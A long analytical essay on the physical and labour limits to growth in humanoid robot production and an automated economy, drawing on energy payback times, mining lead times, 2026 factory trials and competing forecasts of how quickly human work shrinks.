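Even these limits allow rapid growth. Raising production from 200,000 humanoids a year to between 5 and 10 million in three years means doubling it every six to eight months, faster than the one-year doubling that *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates for a whole automated economy using present methods. The humanoid industry can grow this fast while it is small because it takes steel, machine tools and skilled workers from other industries. Once it becomes a large part of the economy, it can't keep growing faster than the industries that supply it.

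The gearbox shortage is a strong reason not to expect tens of millions of humanoids by 2028, but it does not show that growth would stop being exponential. Gearbox factories are themselves built with labour and machines, so a shortage lasting many years would probably mean that the industry lacked the people or equipment to make more gearboxes.

### A billion robots in five years

Todd gets a far higher estimate of annual robot production by starting from the total weight of cars made each year. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If car factories could make half that total weight in robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion and thinks might be possible in under five years. That is 100 to 200 times Denain and Rivière's plausible range.

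Part of the gap exists because Todd allows five years and they allow three. If output kept growing at the rate implied by their plausible range, it would reach between 40 and 140 million after two more years.

Most of the remaining gap comes from using weight as the measure. Car plants make about 0.1 cars per square foot a year, almost the same as the output of humanoids per square foot. A humanoid weighs a twentieth as much as a car, but on these numbers it needs slightly more factory floor. At that rate, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year. Output per square foot may well improve, since the humanoid figure comes from one factory that has yet to reach its target, but it would have to rise about tenfold to match Todd's estimate.

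Parts would also be hard to supply. A billion humanoids would need six billion planetary gearboxes, 2,000 times what the world makes now, and car plants don't have spare machines for making them. Raising output from 16,000 humanoids a year to a billion within five years would also require ninefold growth every year, while the fastest case in the table of demand shocks is 4.65-fold.

Todd presents his figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate and names many of its weaknesses. He asks readers who know about manufacturing whether the conversion is feasible, and suggests that a particular sensor might be the bottleneck. If car factories were unusable, doubling output every year from 10,000 robots would take 17 years to reach a billion. He also guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to 10 times faster than past ones, whereas Denain and Rivière assume ordinary managers and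 engineers. His calculation is good evidence that there is enough metal and general industrial capacity for a billion robots. A figure near 100 million is easier to defend as the number that factories could make in five years, and even that would need 200 times as many planetary gearboxes as now.

### Energy

A few million robots would hardly affect world energy demand, but an automated economy that kept doubling would raise it noticeably. Power stations and solar panels also take energy to build. Their energy payback time is how long they must run to produce as much energy as was used to make them. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is 10 days.

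The payback time sets a maximum growth rate. If all the energy from a set of panels went into making more panels, their number would grow by a tenth each day. For a payback time T, therefore,

g ≤ 1/T,

even if everything besides energy were free.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* extends this idea to other industries by estimating how long each takes to produce enough to replicate its own capacity, including what its suppliers need from it. The table compares an economy that uses today's fuels with one that runs on electricity from solar panels. In both, robots work around the clock, and there are no buildings or equipment for human staff.

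| Industry | Payback with present fuels | Payback with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

Energy has the longest payback in both columns, so it limits growth the most, though only by a small margin in the first column. If energy took no resources to produce, the economy with present fuels would still take between five and six months to double, because it would have to make its machine tools and steel. With solar power, energy is the main reason that growth is slow, since the payback time of electricity alone rules out doubling in less than 13 months.

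An economy that kept growing would have to stop relying on oil fairly soon. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, people have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building four times as much equipment as exists today would use up most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. At the costs projected for 2030, switching to solar power with batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to 17. These figures assume present production methods, so the 11-month starting point is longer than the doubling time in the table. At today's costs, Binder puts the doubling time closer to two years than one.

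Energy therefore slows growth but doesn't stop it, and better technology could speed growth up again. Most of the material in today's solar panels is there to help them survive 25 years outdoors. The series describes a panel that lasts one year, made of thin plastic film that robots unroll across the ground and staple down. A system of these panels, with iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would generate as much energy as it took to build in about 10 days. Including the factories that make it and the time materials spend in production, the system could double in 16 days.

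That limit applies only to the energy system. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains and might well take longer to reproduce. The design also depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and on a battery catalyst that would have to last a year but has been tested for only hundreds of hours. The calculation shows that physics permits much shorter payback times, but it is weaker evidence that engineers could achieve them in the first decade of automation.

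### Metals

Ten million humanoids would weigh about 800,000 tonnes, less than 1 per cent of the weight of the cars made each year. Ordinary metals won't limit the first tens of millions of robots, but a few special ones might. Motors that run hot need magnets containing dysprosium, which comes mostly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Dysprosium makes up so little of the ore that supplying five to 10 times as many magnets could mean mining and processing 50 to 100 times its weight in ore. Ferrite magnets don't need dysprosium but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

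Copper is a better test of what happens when the whole economy expands. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of equipment takes about as much again. Miners have already used the best deposits, and the copper content of typical ore has fallen from 2 per cent in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent today. Halving the copper content doubles the rock a mine has to dig and crush to produce each tonne of copper, and roughly doubles the equipment it needs.

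*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy 10 times as large as today's would mine ore with 0.15 per cent copper and use about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of metal. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, copper atoms are scattered through the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium, which makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust, can replace copper in most electrical uses, with somewhat bulkier wires and motors.

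Poorer ore has little effect on growth because mining is only about 1 per cent of economic output. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed five times as much equipment, the growth rate in the model would fall from 0.788 a year to 0.780. If oil and gas needed five times as much, the growth rate would fall to 0.582.

### Can mines keep up?

These calculations assume that enough mines open on time. On average, a new mine takes more than a decade to go from exploration to a completed feasibility study. Planning and permits take another 1.8 years, and construction and start-up take 2.6. Critics of one-year doubling times argue that robot factories can't multiply faster than the mines that supply them, and that raw material prices would rise sharply long before new mines opened.

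The reply is that an industry can still double every year with a three-year lead time, because builders can start early and open eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. But unfinished mines tie up machines and materials, as with any construction delay.

A small extension of the earlier formula for construction delays shows how much this matters. Suppose that a fraction m of an economy's equipment has a lead time of τ years, the rest starts work immediately, and r is the growth rate without any delay. Then

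g × (1 − m + m × e^(gτ)) = r.

The table starts from an economy that would otherwise double every 12 months.

| Share of equipment that has to wait | Lead time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 years | 13 months |
| 10% | 3 years | 16 months |
| All of it | 3 years | 29 months |
| 1% | 14 years | 25 months |

The reply is right about the long-run growth rate. Even if all equipment had to wait three years, the economy would double in less than that time. A delay that applied only to mines would barely affect growth. The last row is more worrying, but it overstates the problem because it assumes that the full cost of a mine is committed 14 years ahead. Most of the money is spent on construction near the end. Surveyors have also found about 2.1 billion tonnes of copper, enough to double the total ever mined and almost double it again without new discoveries.

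The critics have a better case about the first few years. Nobody has begun building the extra mines that a sudden robot boom would need, so the industry would at first have to rely on existing mines and scrap, and outbid other users for supplies. Mining companies might also be slow to respond, because they have often lost money by expanding just before prices fell. Long lead times would therefore delay growth by a few years and slow it slightly after that.

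Some lead times consist mostly of waiting in a queue. Customers wait years for a large power transformer, but according to *The AI Industrial Explosion* a factory takes only about three months to make one. More factories would shorten the queue, but they would not shorten the roughly 90 days that an advanced computer chip spends in production.

### Growth in a finite space

Only limits that people and machines can't expand, such as land and sunlight, can end exponential growth. Gearbox plants, mines and power stations aren't limits of this kind, because people and machines can build more of them.

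According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a population of replicating machines can keep growing exponentially only if it has plenty of materials and energy, somewhere to put its waste and enough room, and if its members survive long enough to reproduce. If any of these conditions fails, growth can slow to a polynomial rate, with the population increasing as the square or cube of time, for example, or it can stop.

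One example is a factory on the Moon that uses only local materials. Each factory occupies a square plot and builds copies of itself on the plots next to it. At first the number of factories doubles every round, but soon those in the middle have neighbours on all sides and nowhere to build. In one such layout, there are 2n² − 6n + 8 factories after n rounds, when n is at least 3.

| Rounds | Factories if all can build | Factories on adjacent plots |
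|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 148 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 688 |

The change happens because only factories at the edge can reproduce. In a patch of N factories, the number at the edge is proportional to √N, so

dN/dt = c√N,

where c depends on how fast each factory builds. The solution is quadratic:

N = (√N₀ + ct/2)²,

where N₀ is the number at the start. Every time the patch becomes four times as large, its percentage growth rate halves.

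Factories on Earth don't have to build next door. They can ship machines to an empty site on another continent, and each new site starts its own period of exponential growth. Freitas and Merkle note that starting in many separate places postpones the change to polynomial growth. Crowding becomes serious only when few good sites remain anywhere. If K is the largest number that the environment can support and R is the growth rate with unlimited room, a common way to describe this is the logistic equation,

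dN/dt = RN × (1 − N/K).

Growth is close to exponential while N is small relative to K. The proportional growth rate falls to half its original value when N reaches half of K, and to zero when N reaches K.

In a solar-powered economy, K depends on how much sunlight the panels can collect. Covering all the land on Earth with the thin panels described in *The AI Industrial Explosion* would supply about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from the 18 terawatts the world uses now. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold, which is between 11 and 12 doublings. The second limit is nine times as high as the first, but at one doubling a year, energy use would reach it only about three years later.

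Machines could also leave Earth. Forethought estimates that collecting sunlight elsewhere in the solar system could raise the energy supply another billionfold, or 30 more doublings. But a population that spreads outward in all directions can't occupy space faster than it travels. Freitas and Merkle give the example of interstellar probes that take 500 years to copy themselves and travel at a tenth of the speed of light. Their number grows exponentially at first, while each probe can still reach an unused star in time. Later it grows only as the cube of time, like the volume of an expanding sphere, and building the probes faster no longer speeds this up.

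## Which work still needs people, and how fast that is changing

Robots could run out of people to do the work that robots can't do long before they run out of room to multiply. How soon depends on the human share of the work and on λ, the rate at which that share shrinks. The four views rest on very different guesses about both.

The human share is close to 1 today because the labour content w counts jobs that people hold now, and robots have taken over very few of those so far. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, but the welding and lifting they do is no longer anyone's job, so it isn't part of w. Growth depends on how much of the remaining work machines could take over, and how quickly.

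### Sorting the work into tasks

The most detailed estimate is in Part 5 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder used his input-output model to work out what an economy devoted entirely to growth would look like, then looked up which occupations its industries employ. Most are heavy-industry trades. He broke these occupations down into work activities using O*NET, a US government database, and weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it. He then sorted the activities by what a machine would need to do them.

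More than half of the tasks need no physical presence, because they are either unnecessary or could be done by a remote worker. These are mostly routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. Another 6 per cent involve operating machines such as cars and cranes, where the person only watches and steers. In 8 per cent, somebody reads an instrument, measures a part or inspects something by eye. The other 33 per cent require movement and dexterity.

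Binder divides this manual third by where people do it. Half of it is factory work, which should be the easiest to automate because engineers can design the building, the machines and the flow of parts to suit robots. Field work, mostly outdoors and on changing sites, makes up 32 per cent. The last 18 per cent is maintenance and repair, which includes installing new equipment. Breakdowns are not routine, and a mechanic often has to work in whatever space other people's equipment leaves.

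With a fixed workforce, robots can raise output by at most a factor of 1/(1 − f), so each of these groups implies a ceiling.

| Work left to people | Share of all tasks | Maximum output compared with people alone | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All manual work | 33% | 3 times | 1.6 |
| Field and repair work | 16.5% | 6 times | 2.6 |
| Repair and installation only | 6% | 17 times | 4.1 |

Automating all the office work, driving and inspection in heavy industry would therefore allow fewer than two doublings of robot output. If robots also did all the handwork in factories, output could double once more.

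The percentages are imprecise because Binder counted tasks, not hours. If O*NET lists ten tasks for a mechanic and three are paperwork, he treats the job as 30 per cent office work, although the mechanic may spend nearly the whole day with a spanner. If manual work took half of all hours instead of a third, automating everything else would only double output. If repair took 12 per cent of hours instead of 6, automating everything except repair could multiply output by at most about 8 instead of 17.

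Binder expects only part of the manual third to resist automation. He guesses that if engineers had to automate everything today, they would fail on a few per cent of the work. A human share of 3 per cent would allow 33 times the output of people alone, or five doublings. He admits that he hasn't graded the difficulty of each construction task, which he says would be the rigorous way to settle the question. He thinks robots could manage trench work, tying steel reinforcement and bolting beams, based on a general impression that the pieces are large and the work is coarse.

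He worries most about work done by feel where a camera can't see, such as on a connector behind a flange, and about handling floppy things, above all cables. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and tape wires, but none can lay out a whole wiring harness, the branching bundle of cables inside a car or an appliance. Robot makers can't easily avoid cable work, since power and signals have to reach every joint of a humanoid.

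Engineers could avoid much of the awkward work by designing plants differently. Some firms already build and test whole power rooms in a factory and ship them to the site as single units. A repair crew can pull out a failed module and fix it on a bench, as airlines do. In a new plant, parts could slide into place on pins and connect through fittings made for machines. Such designs would help later factories more than the first ones, which would be full of equipment designed for human hands.

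### If software can't do the office work

All of these ceilings assume AI that can do essentially any job a person could do remotely. Binder writes that current language models can't do this. If robots instead learned every manual task before software could do any of the remote work, people might still have to do up to 53 per cent of the tasks. At 53 per cent, output couldn't double, though some of the paperwork may turn out to be unnecessary.

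Binder expects an AI that could do all remote work to be able to operate robots too. Some remote jobs require real-time control, spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move, and an AI with those skills could learn to operate a machine as a person does, passably within hours and skilfully within months. This is plausible for an AI that can do every remote job, but bookkeeping and purchasing need none of these skills, so software could take over most of the office half while robots were still poor at manual work. That would put the industry in the first row of the table, with a ceiling of 3.

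There is already good evidence that automated systems can replace human machine operators. Driverless taxis carry passengers in more than ten US cities, mines increasingly use driverless trucks, and automated cranes stack containers with nobody in the cab. But these systems still work only under limited conditions. The taxi company Waymo has to map each new city and adapt its software before it can start there.

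### The robot factory in Liuzhou

In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, where robots help make other robots. Production started on 12 September, and Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) gives the planned capacity as more than 10,000 humanoids a year. The plant makes the legged Walker S and the wheeled Cruzr.

Cruzr robots take parts off pallets, stack them, load them and carry them between stations. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* reports that dedicated machines, robot arms and human workers still do much of the precision assembly. A humanoid contains more than 2,000 screws, and robot arms in Liuzhou help workers drive them, according to Kiến Thức's Vietnamese report *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*. Each finished robot then goes through more than four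 hours of tests, and driverless vehicles take it to automated storage.

The Polish daily Rzeczpospolita writes that machines have replaced people in repetitive physical work there, which is hard to reconcile with workers driving screws. The news site MixNews points out that UBTECH hasn't published the share of the work that its robots do, which could settle the matter.

We can still make a rough guess by supposing that unloading, stacking and carrying make up a fifth of the work in the plant, and that the Cruzr robots do all of it. If the plant does 10 to 39 per cent of the work of making a humanoid, as the figures for cars and industrial machinery suggest, f is 2 to 8 per cent. The same number of people along the supply chain could then make 2 to 8 per cent more robots. UBTECH's vice-president Pang Jianxin credits China's suppliers of gears, actuators and sensors for the industry's rapid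 growth, and most of the work takes place in their factories.

The output figures are also only plans. UBTECH designed the line to finish a robot every ten minutes. MixNews notes that this isn't how long each robot takes to build, because many are at different stages at once. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,700 hours, or one eight-hour shift a day for some 210 days. If the line ran day and night, it would make over 50,000 a year. UBTECH may be planning around its human staff, or it may not expect to sell that many. UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo, but only 921 were full-size.

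### What robots did on factory floors in 2026

Several other companies have published results for robots that work without a person steering them. Xiaomi tests humanoids in its car factory, and TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports their success rates. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes ZhaoFeng, a bearing maker that uses about a dozen humanoids from the Chinese firm Leju. Fakti.bg's *How Google’s Humanoid Robots Started Working at the Mercedes Factory* covers tests with new control software from Google. BMW ran its trial of the Figure 02 humanoid in 2025 and reported on it in 2026.

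The last row of the table comes from a test bench on which a company compared four freely available robot models under the same conditions. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a page for a developers' event, gives the main results. A dash means the reports contain no figure.

| Robot | Work | Success rate | Time per part | Needs help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi humanoid | Loading self-tapping nuts | 98% | – | – |
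| Xiaomi humanoid | Sorting console side panels | 90% | – | – |
| Leju Kuavo at ZhaoFeng | Loading parts into machines | Over 98% | 35–40 seconds | – |
| Apptronik Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz | Assembling and packing components | 96% | – | – |
| Figure 02 at BMW | Placing sheet metal for welding | – | 50 seconds | – |
| Robot arm on test bench | Moving objects between boxes | – | 20 times a person's | About every 4 minutes |

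All of this work is picking things up and putting them somewhere, with some simple assembly. It belongs to the half of the manual third that is factory work. None of the robots did field work or repairs.

The most impressive figure comes from Xiaomi, whose robot's success rate at loading nuts rose from 90.2 to 98 per cent in four months, one percentage point below that of human workers. In November, Xiaomi showed its humanoids sorting console panels for a full eight-hour shift. The company says nobody had to intervene, but *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) notes that Xiaomi gave neither the number of parts sorted nor the success rate for the shift. eWEEK's *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock* reports that, for an earlier trial, Xiaomi had published no independent check and no count of how often operators stepped in.

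Humanoid robots still do very little work in total. In a year, the humanoids at ZhaoFeng ran for about 1,000 hours and handled 60,000 parts. A skilled worker needs about 15 seconds per part, so if each part took one loading cycle, that worker could have handled them all in 250 hours, or a little over six 40-hour weeks. The robots first needed some 15,000 practice grasps because their hands couldn't hold the parts steadily.

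BMW's robot handled 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. According to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, the robot did only one operation, in an area BMW had prepared for it, while the people around it moved between tasks and dealt with problems. The article also reports that a different part or an unexpected situation can slow a humanoid down or stop it.

Teaching a robot even one small job can take a whole project. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a robot that had to put an accessory bag into the space left in a package. The robot used a vision-language-action model, a type of AI that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Engineers had to refine the hardware, control software, data collection and training to get it working on site. If every task needed this much attention,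 λ would depend on how many teams there were to do this work. Epoch AI likewise identifies transfer to new settings as the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations show robots that engineers have tuned for one task in one place.

### How much human work a failure costs

A success rate of 98 per cent doesn't mean that people have only 2 per cent of the work left. Suppose that a robot needs help in a fraction q of its attempts, and that each rescue takes a person as long as doing the task h times. The human work that remains is then

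human work left = q × h.

Walking over, clearing a jam and restarting the robot might take a worker as long as ten ordinary cycles. At Xiaomi's original success rate of 90.2 per cent, dealing with failures would then be 98 per cent as much work as loading the nuts by hand. At a success rate of 98 per cent, it would be a fifth as much. Almost all of the saving in labour therefore comes from the last few points of reliability. The worker might have less to do than this, because a robot that detects a mistake can try again by itself, as Xiaomi says its robots do.

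A slow robot that needs frequent help can create more human work than it saves. In *Introducing PhAIL*, a company reports its own test of models controlling a robot arm that moved items one by one from one box to another. Each model did hundreds of runs, and the operator didn't know which model was in control. The best model worked at 5 per cent of a person's speed and needed help about every four minutes. In that time it did what a person does in 12 seconds, so it saved human work only if the helper could fix each problem in less than 12 seconds.

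These were freely available models in April 2026, and the systems that companies tune for their own factories are clearly better. But the measure is the right one. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper presenting another robot model, proposes reporting the mean time between interventions, the average time a robot works before somebody has to step in. It argues that in production, frequent interventions as small errors build up over hours often cost more than a single failure at a difficult task. None of the factory results in the table includes this number.

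Speed matters much less, because it doesn't change the limit on output. Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day. Even slow robots would free everyone who used to do a task if they never needed help.

### Can robots manage without a sense of touch?

Rodney Brooks, one of the best-known roboticists, thinks today's humanoids will not learn to use their hands as people do. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its skin, and people constantly rely on them to adjust their grip. Brooks argues that most robot developers don't try to reproduce this sense, so their robots can't learn from it however many videos or demonstrations they train on. He says no robot hand has yet shown much general dexterity.

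Soft materials are hard for robots to handle. A robot separating two pieces of fabric will distort them if it presses too hard and fail to pick them up if it presses too lightly, according to People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

Binder agrees that robot hands are much worse than human ones but thinks this matters little for production. People whose fingertips are anaesthetised become clumsy, yet they can still lift a full glass without spilling it. Some people who have lost their hands use a split hook, two rigid fingers on a cable, to farm, weld and do construction work. A factory can also bolt the tool straight onto the robot, which then doesn't need to grip anything.

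These examples are strong evidence against the claim that manual work requires hands like ours. They are weaker evidence about the near future, because the people in them have human brains and many have practised for years. They show what clumsy hands can do under intelligent control, which robots lack, so Binder's argument again depends on AI that matches people at thinking.

Recent demonstrations favour Binder somewhat. The US robotics company Physical Intelligence says that in 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of household tasks he considered beyond current robots, including spreading peanut butter, washing a greasy pan and putting a key in a lock. Within months the company had shown its robots doing most of them, using cameras and simple grippers with no sense of touch. Holson has since set harder tasks, which no robot has done yet.

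Developers are also starting to give robots some sense of touch. Xiaomi's nut-loading robot combines cameras with touch sensing, according to Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* (2026). That makes the barrier Brooks describes less likely to be permanent, although it also suggests he is right that touch is useful. The remaining disagreement is about work done entirely by feel. Binder himself thinks this may take longest to automate, so he and Brooks may be only a few percentage points apart on f. Those points matter a great deal, because a human share of 1 per cent allows five times as much output as one of 5 per cent.

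### Bodies, software and upkeep

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep themselves running and multiply without any human work. This would require automating mines, power stations and chip factories as well as robot production. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

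Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about why present humanoids aren't more useful. Cotra mainly blames the software. If that's right, the robots factories are already making could become far more useful as soon as the software improved. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, because their hands are too crude and they use too much energy, break too often and cost too much to repair.

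One way to test whether a robot is limited by its body or its software is to have a person control it remotely. If the robot can then do a task, its body is good enough for that task. Remotely controlled robots have loaded dishwashers, folded laundry and cooked a steak, which suggests that software is the main problem for light work. Binder knows of few examples that involve tools or much force, so the test is inconclusive for heavier jobs.

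Training data also make a large difference to what the same robot body can do. The US company Figure tested its humanoids on tidying rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never seen. Market Business News reports that they completed 56 per cent of the trials, compared with 9 per cent for a version not trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, with other conditions kept the same. This supports Cotra, but a robot that fails to finish almost half its jobs in a new place is still far from being able to repair machinery on its own.

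Bayesian Investor holds almost the reverse of Cotra's position on software and still expects robots sooner. On this view, robot software already learns about as well as people do and mainly needs more data and computing power, so ordinary hardware engineering is holding robots back. The results from 2026 don't fit this very well. A worker who has loaded one kind of part can usually load another after a few minutes, whereas the robots at ZhaoFeng needed thousands of practice grasps. That is a software problem, though more data and computing power may well solve it.

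Upkeep is Lee's best argument, and it affects growth in a way that the simple model leaves out. Human work on new robots rises with output, but human work on repairs rises with the number of robots in use. If each robot needs u worker-years of human repair a year, H people can keep at most

maximum robot stock = H / u

robots running, even if building them takes no human work at all. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week. If a person needed two hours for each repair, that would be about 100 hours a year, or 0.05 worker-years. A million people could then keep 20 million robots running, a fifth of the final stock in the simple model at f = 0.9. For the stock to keep growing, robots would have to become more reliable or learn to repair each other.

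Robots can already do a little of their own upkeep. UBTECH says its Walker S2 can swap its own battery in about three minutes, according to MixNews. But the published results of factory trials don't include how many hours technicians spent on the robots, so nobody outside these companies can estimate u.

Lee supports his caution with the example of Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour. Six years ago they worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee suspects that repairs, human maintenance and low profits slowed it down. The comparison is limited because a robot that does a factory worker's job all day earns far more than one that delivers a sandwich. But the example still shows that a machine can be technically ready for years before it takes over much work.

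They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, restarting the factories could take decades, because thousands of specialists know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating those jobs is profitable, and that a more capable AI could work out much of it by trial and error. Her first reply is more convincing for chip factories, where the profits are obvious, than for the small suppliers further up a robot's supply chain.

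### What the forecasts imply for λ

These forecasts give dates and not rates, but a date can be turned into a rate. If the human share falls steadily from 1 to 0.01 in T years, then

λ = ln(100) / T, or about 4.6 / T.

The table does this for each forecast, using a human share of 1 per cent for "no longer needs people" and four years for Bayesian Investor's date of about 2030. It also includes Jones and Tonetti's historical rate of 2 per cent a year.

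| Forecast or estimate | Years to reach 1% | λ per year | Human share halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Investor | 4 | 1.15 | 7 months |
| Cotra | 10 | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Lee (median) | 50 | 0.09 | 7.5 years |
| Jones and Tonetti's historical rate | 230 | 0.02 | 35 years |

At Cotra's rate, the output that a constant workforce allows would double every 18 months. Machines with a self-reproduction rate of 0.6 a year would double every 14 months, so people would still be the limit, though not by much. Machines would be the limit only at Bayesian Investor's rate.

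Bayesian Investor reads Jones's slow case as meaning that robots able to do general labour will arrive in the 2040s or later, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement about economic growth to this date. That reading depends heavily on "or later", because if 2 per cent of the remaining work were automated each year, people would still be doing about two-thirds of their present work in 2045.

The steady decline in the human share of work is a simplification, and it probably doesn't fit Lee's forecast. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with fairly simple machines, hire people for the rest and then expand production. The human share would fall quickly at first and then hardly at all. If people do 1 to 5 per cent of the work, output can be 20 to 100 times what they could produce alone. Someone can therefore agree with Lee that full automation is 50 years away and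 still expect a large increase in robots well before then.

The deployment record is still too short to choose between these rates. Xiaomi's failure rate at loading nuts halved about every seven or eight weeks, which is faster than any rate in the table. But this was one workstation, and the human share of the whole supply chain falls only when people can leave one task after another. City News Service reports that humanoids aren't expected to do harder tasks in car production, such as wiring, welding, painting or polishing, for at least another eight years. Fixed robot arms already weld and paint many cars, so the forecast for those two tasks has little bearing on f. It matters more for wiring, which no machine can do from start to finish.

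The number of robots at work is also a poor guide to f. According to Centrum.cz, Renault plans to go from ten humanoids at the end of 2026 to 350 a year later, although the company calls human dexterity irreplaceable. If all 350 carry boxes, f will be the same as it was when ten robots carried them.

### A measurement that would reveal λ

Cotra would like someone to map everything needed to keep AI systems running, count how many people all of it requires, and track that number over time. She guesses that it is tens of millions today.

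For robots, the equivalent is the number of human hours needed to make one robot of a given design, from the mine to the final test, including repairs to the robots that help. Statisticians would have to measure this every year. If it fell from 1,000 hours to 800 in a year, a workforce of constant size could make 25 per cent more robots. The continuous rate of decline would be ln(1,000/800), or about 0.22 a year, and at that rate the hours would halve about every three years.

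Human hours also fall when engineers find a design that takes less work of every kind. To isolate λ, researchers could take a fixed list of tasks, such as Binder's, and record every year what fraction of each task's hours people still work. Measuring hours would also correct the main weakness of Binder's estimate.

A robot maker's own figures would help, but they could mislead if they left out suppliers. If UBTECH began to buy finished actuators, human hours in Liuzhou would fall even though people still did the same work in a supplier's factory. The count therefore has to include suppliers' hours, which could be estimated from input-output tables, though only after a delay of several years. Until then, UBTECH, Xiaomi and others could most easily publish human hours per robot and the mean time between interventions.

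A single year's decline wouldn't be enough, since companies automate the easy tasks first. If human hours per robot fell by 20 per cent one year, then 10, then 5, and the percentage kept halving, a fixed workforce could never make more than about one and a half times as many robots per year as it did at the start.

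## How far the remaining human work can be stretched

A robot industry short of electricians can wait for a machine that does wiring, or try to build more robots per hour of electricians' work. For example, machines could cut and label the cables beforehand, or make connectors so precisely that nobody has to refit them. The limit of 1/(1 − f) excludes this possibility because it assumes that every robot takes a fixed amount of each kind of work. If that assumption is too strict, people who do a tenth of the work could support far more than ten times the output.

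### A softer limit

Economists relax the assumption by setting σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, above 0. If σ is below 1, there is still a limit, but it is higher than when σ is 0.

As before, people who leave the automated tasks for the others multiply output by 1/(1 − f), as long as robots keep pace. But robots can do more than keep pace, and their extra work partly makes up for the shortage of human work. In the task model that Trammell and Korinek and Jones and Tonetti both use, unlimited robot labour multiplies output again, by (1/(1 − f))^(σ/(1−σ)). The two factors together give

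maximum output = (H / w) × (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ)).

With f = 0.9, moving people to the tasks robots can't do raises output tenfold, whatever σ is. The robots' extra work raises it another tenfold at σ = 0.5, for a hundredfold increase in total, but has no effect at σ = 0. The table gives maximum output as a multiple of what the same people could make without robots.

| Capability share (f) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
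|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 27 | 100 | 2,200 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 150 | 1,100 | 120,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 4.6 million |

The σ = 0 column matches Amdahl's law in computing, which limits how much a program can gain from extra processors if part of it has to run in sequence. A commenter on Forethought's note on industrial growth rejects its analysis partly because it ignores this law. The law holds only if nothing can make up for the slow part, and the other columns show how quickly the limit rises when something can. The largest figures aren't believable as forecasts, since energy and materials would run short long before a million people supported trillions of robots a year.

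As in Aghion and colleagues' model, substitution also raises the growth rate that human labour allows:

growth of human-limited output = n + λ/(1 − σ).

With a constant workforce, output's doubling time is therefore (1 − σ) times the human share's halving time. At Cotra's rate and σ = 0.3, output could double about every 13 months instead of every 18. That is slightly faster than machines could double at a self-reproduction rate of 0.6 a year, so people would no longer be the limit, though they narrowly are at σ = 0. At Lee's rate, output would double about every five years instead of every seven and a half, so people would still be the limit by a wide margin.

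### The cost in robots

Getting close to the softer limit takes a great many robots. At σ = 0.5, with M as the worker-years of labour that robots supply each year and w = 1,

output = 1 / (f²/M + (1 − f)²/H).

The table applies this to the earlier example of a million people and f = 0.9, with each robot doing the work of one person. The last two columns show how many robots one more robot or one more person would add to annual production when σ = 0.5.

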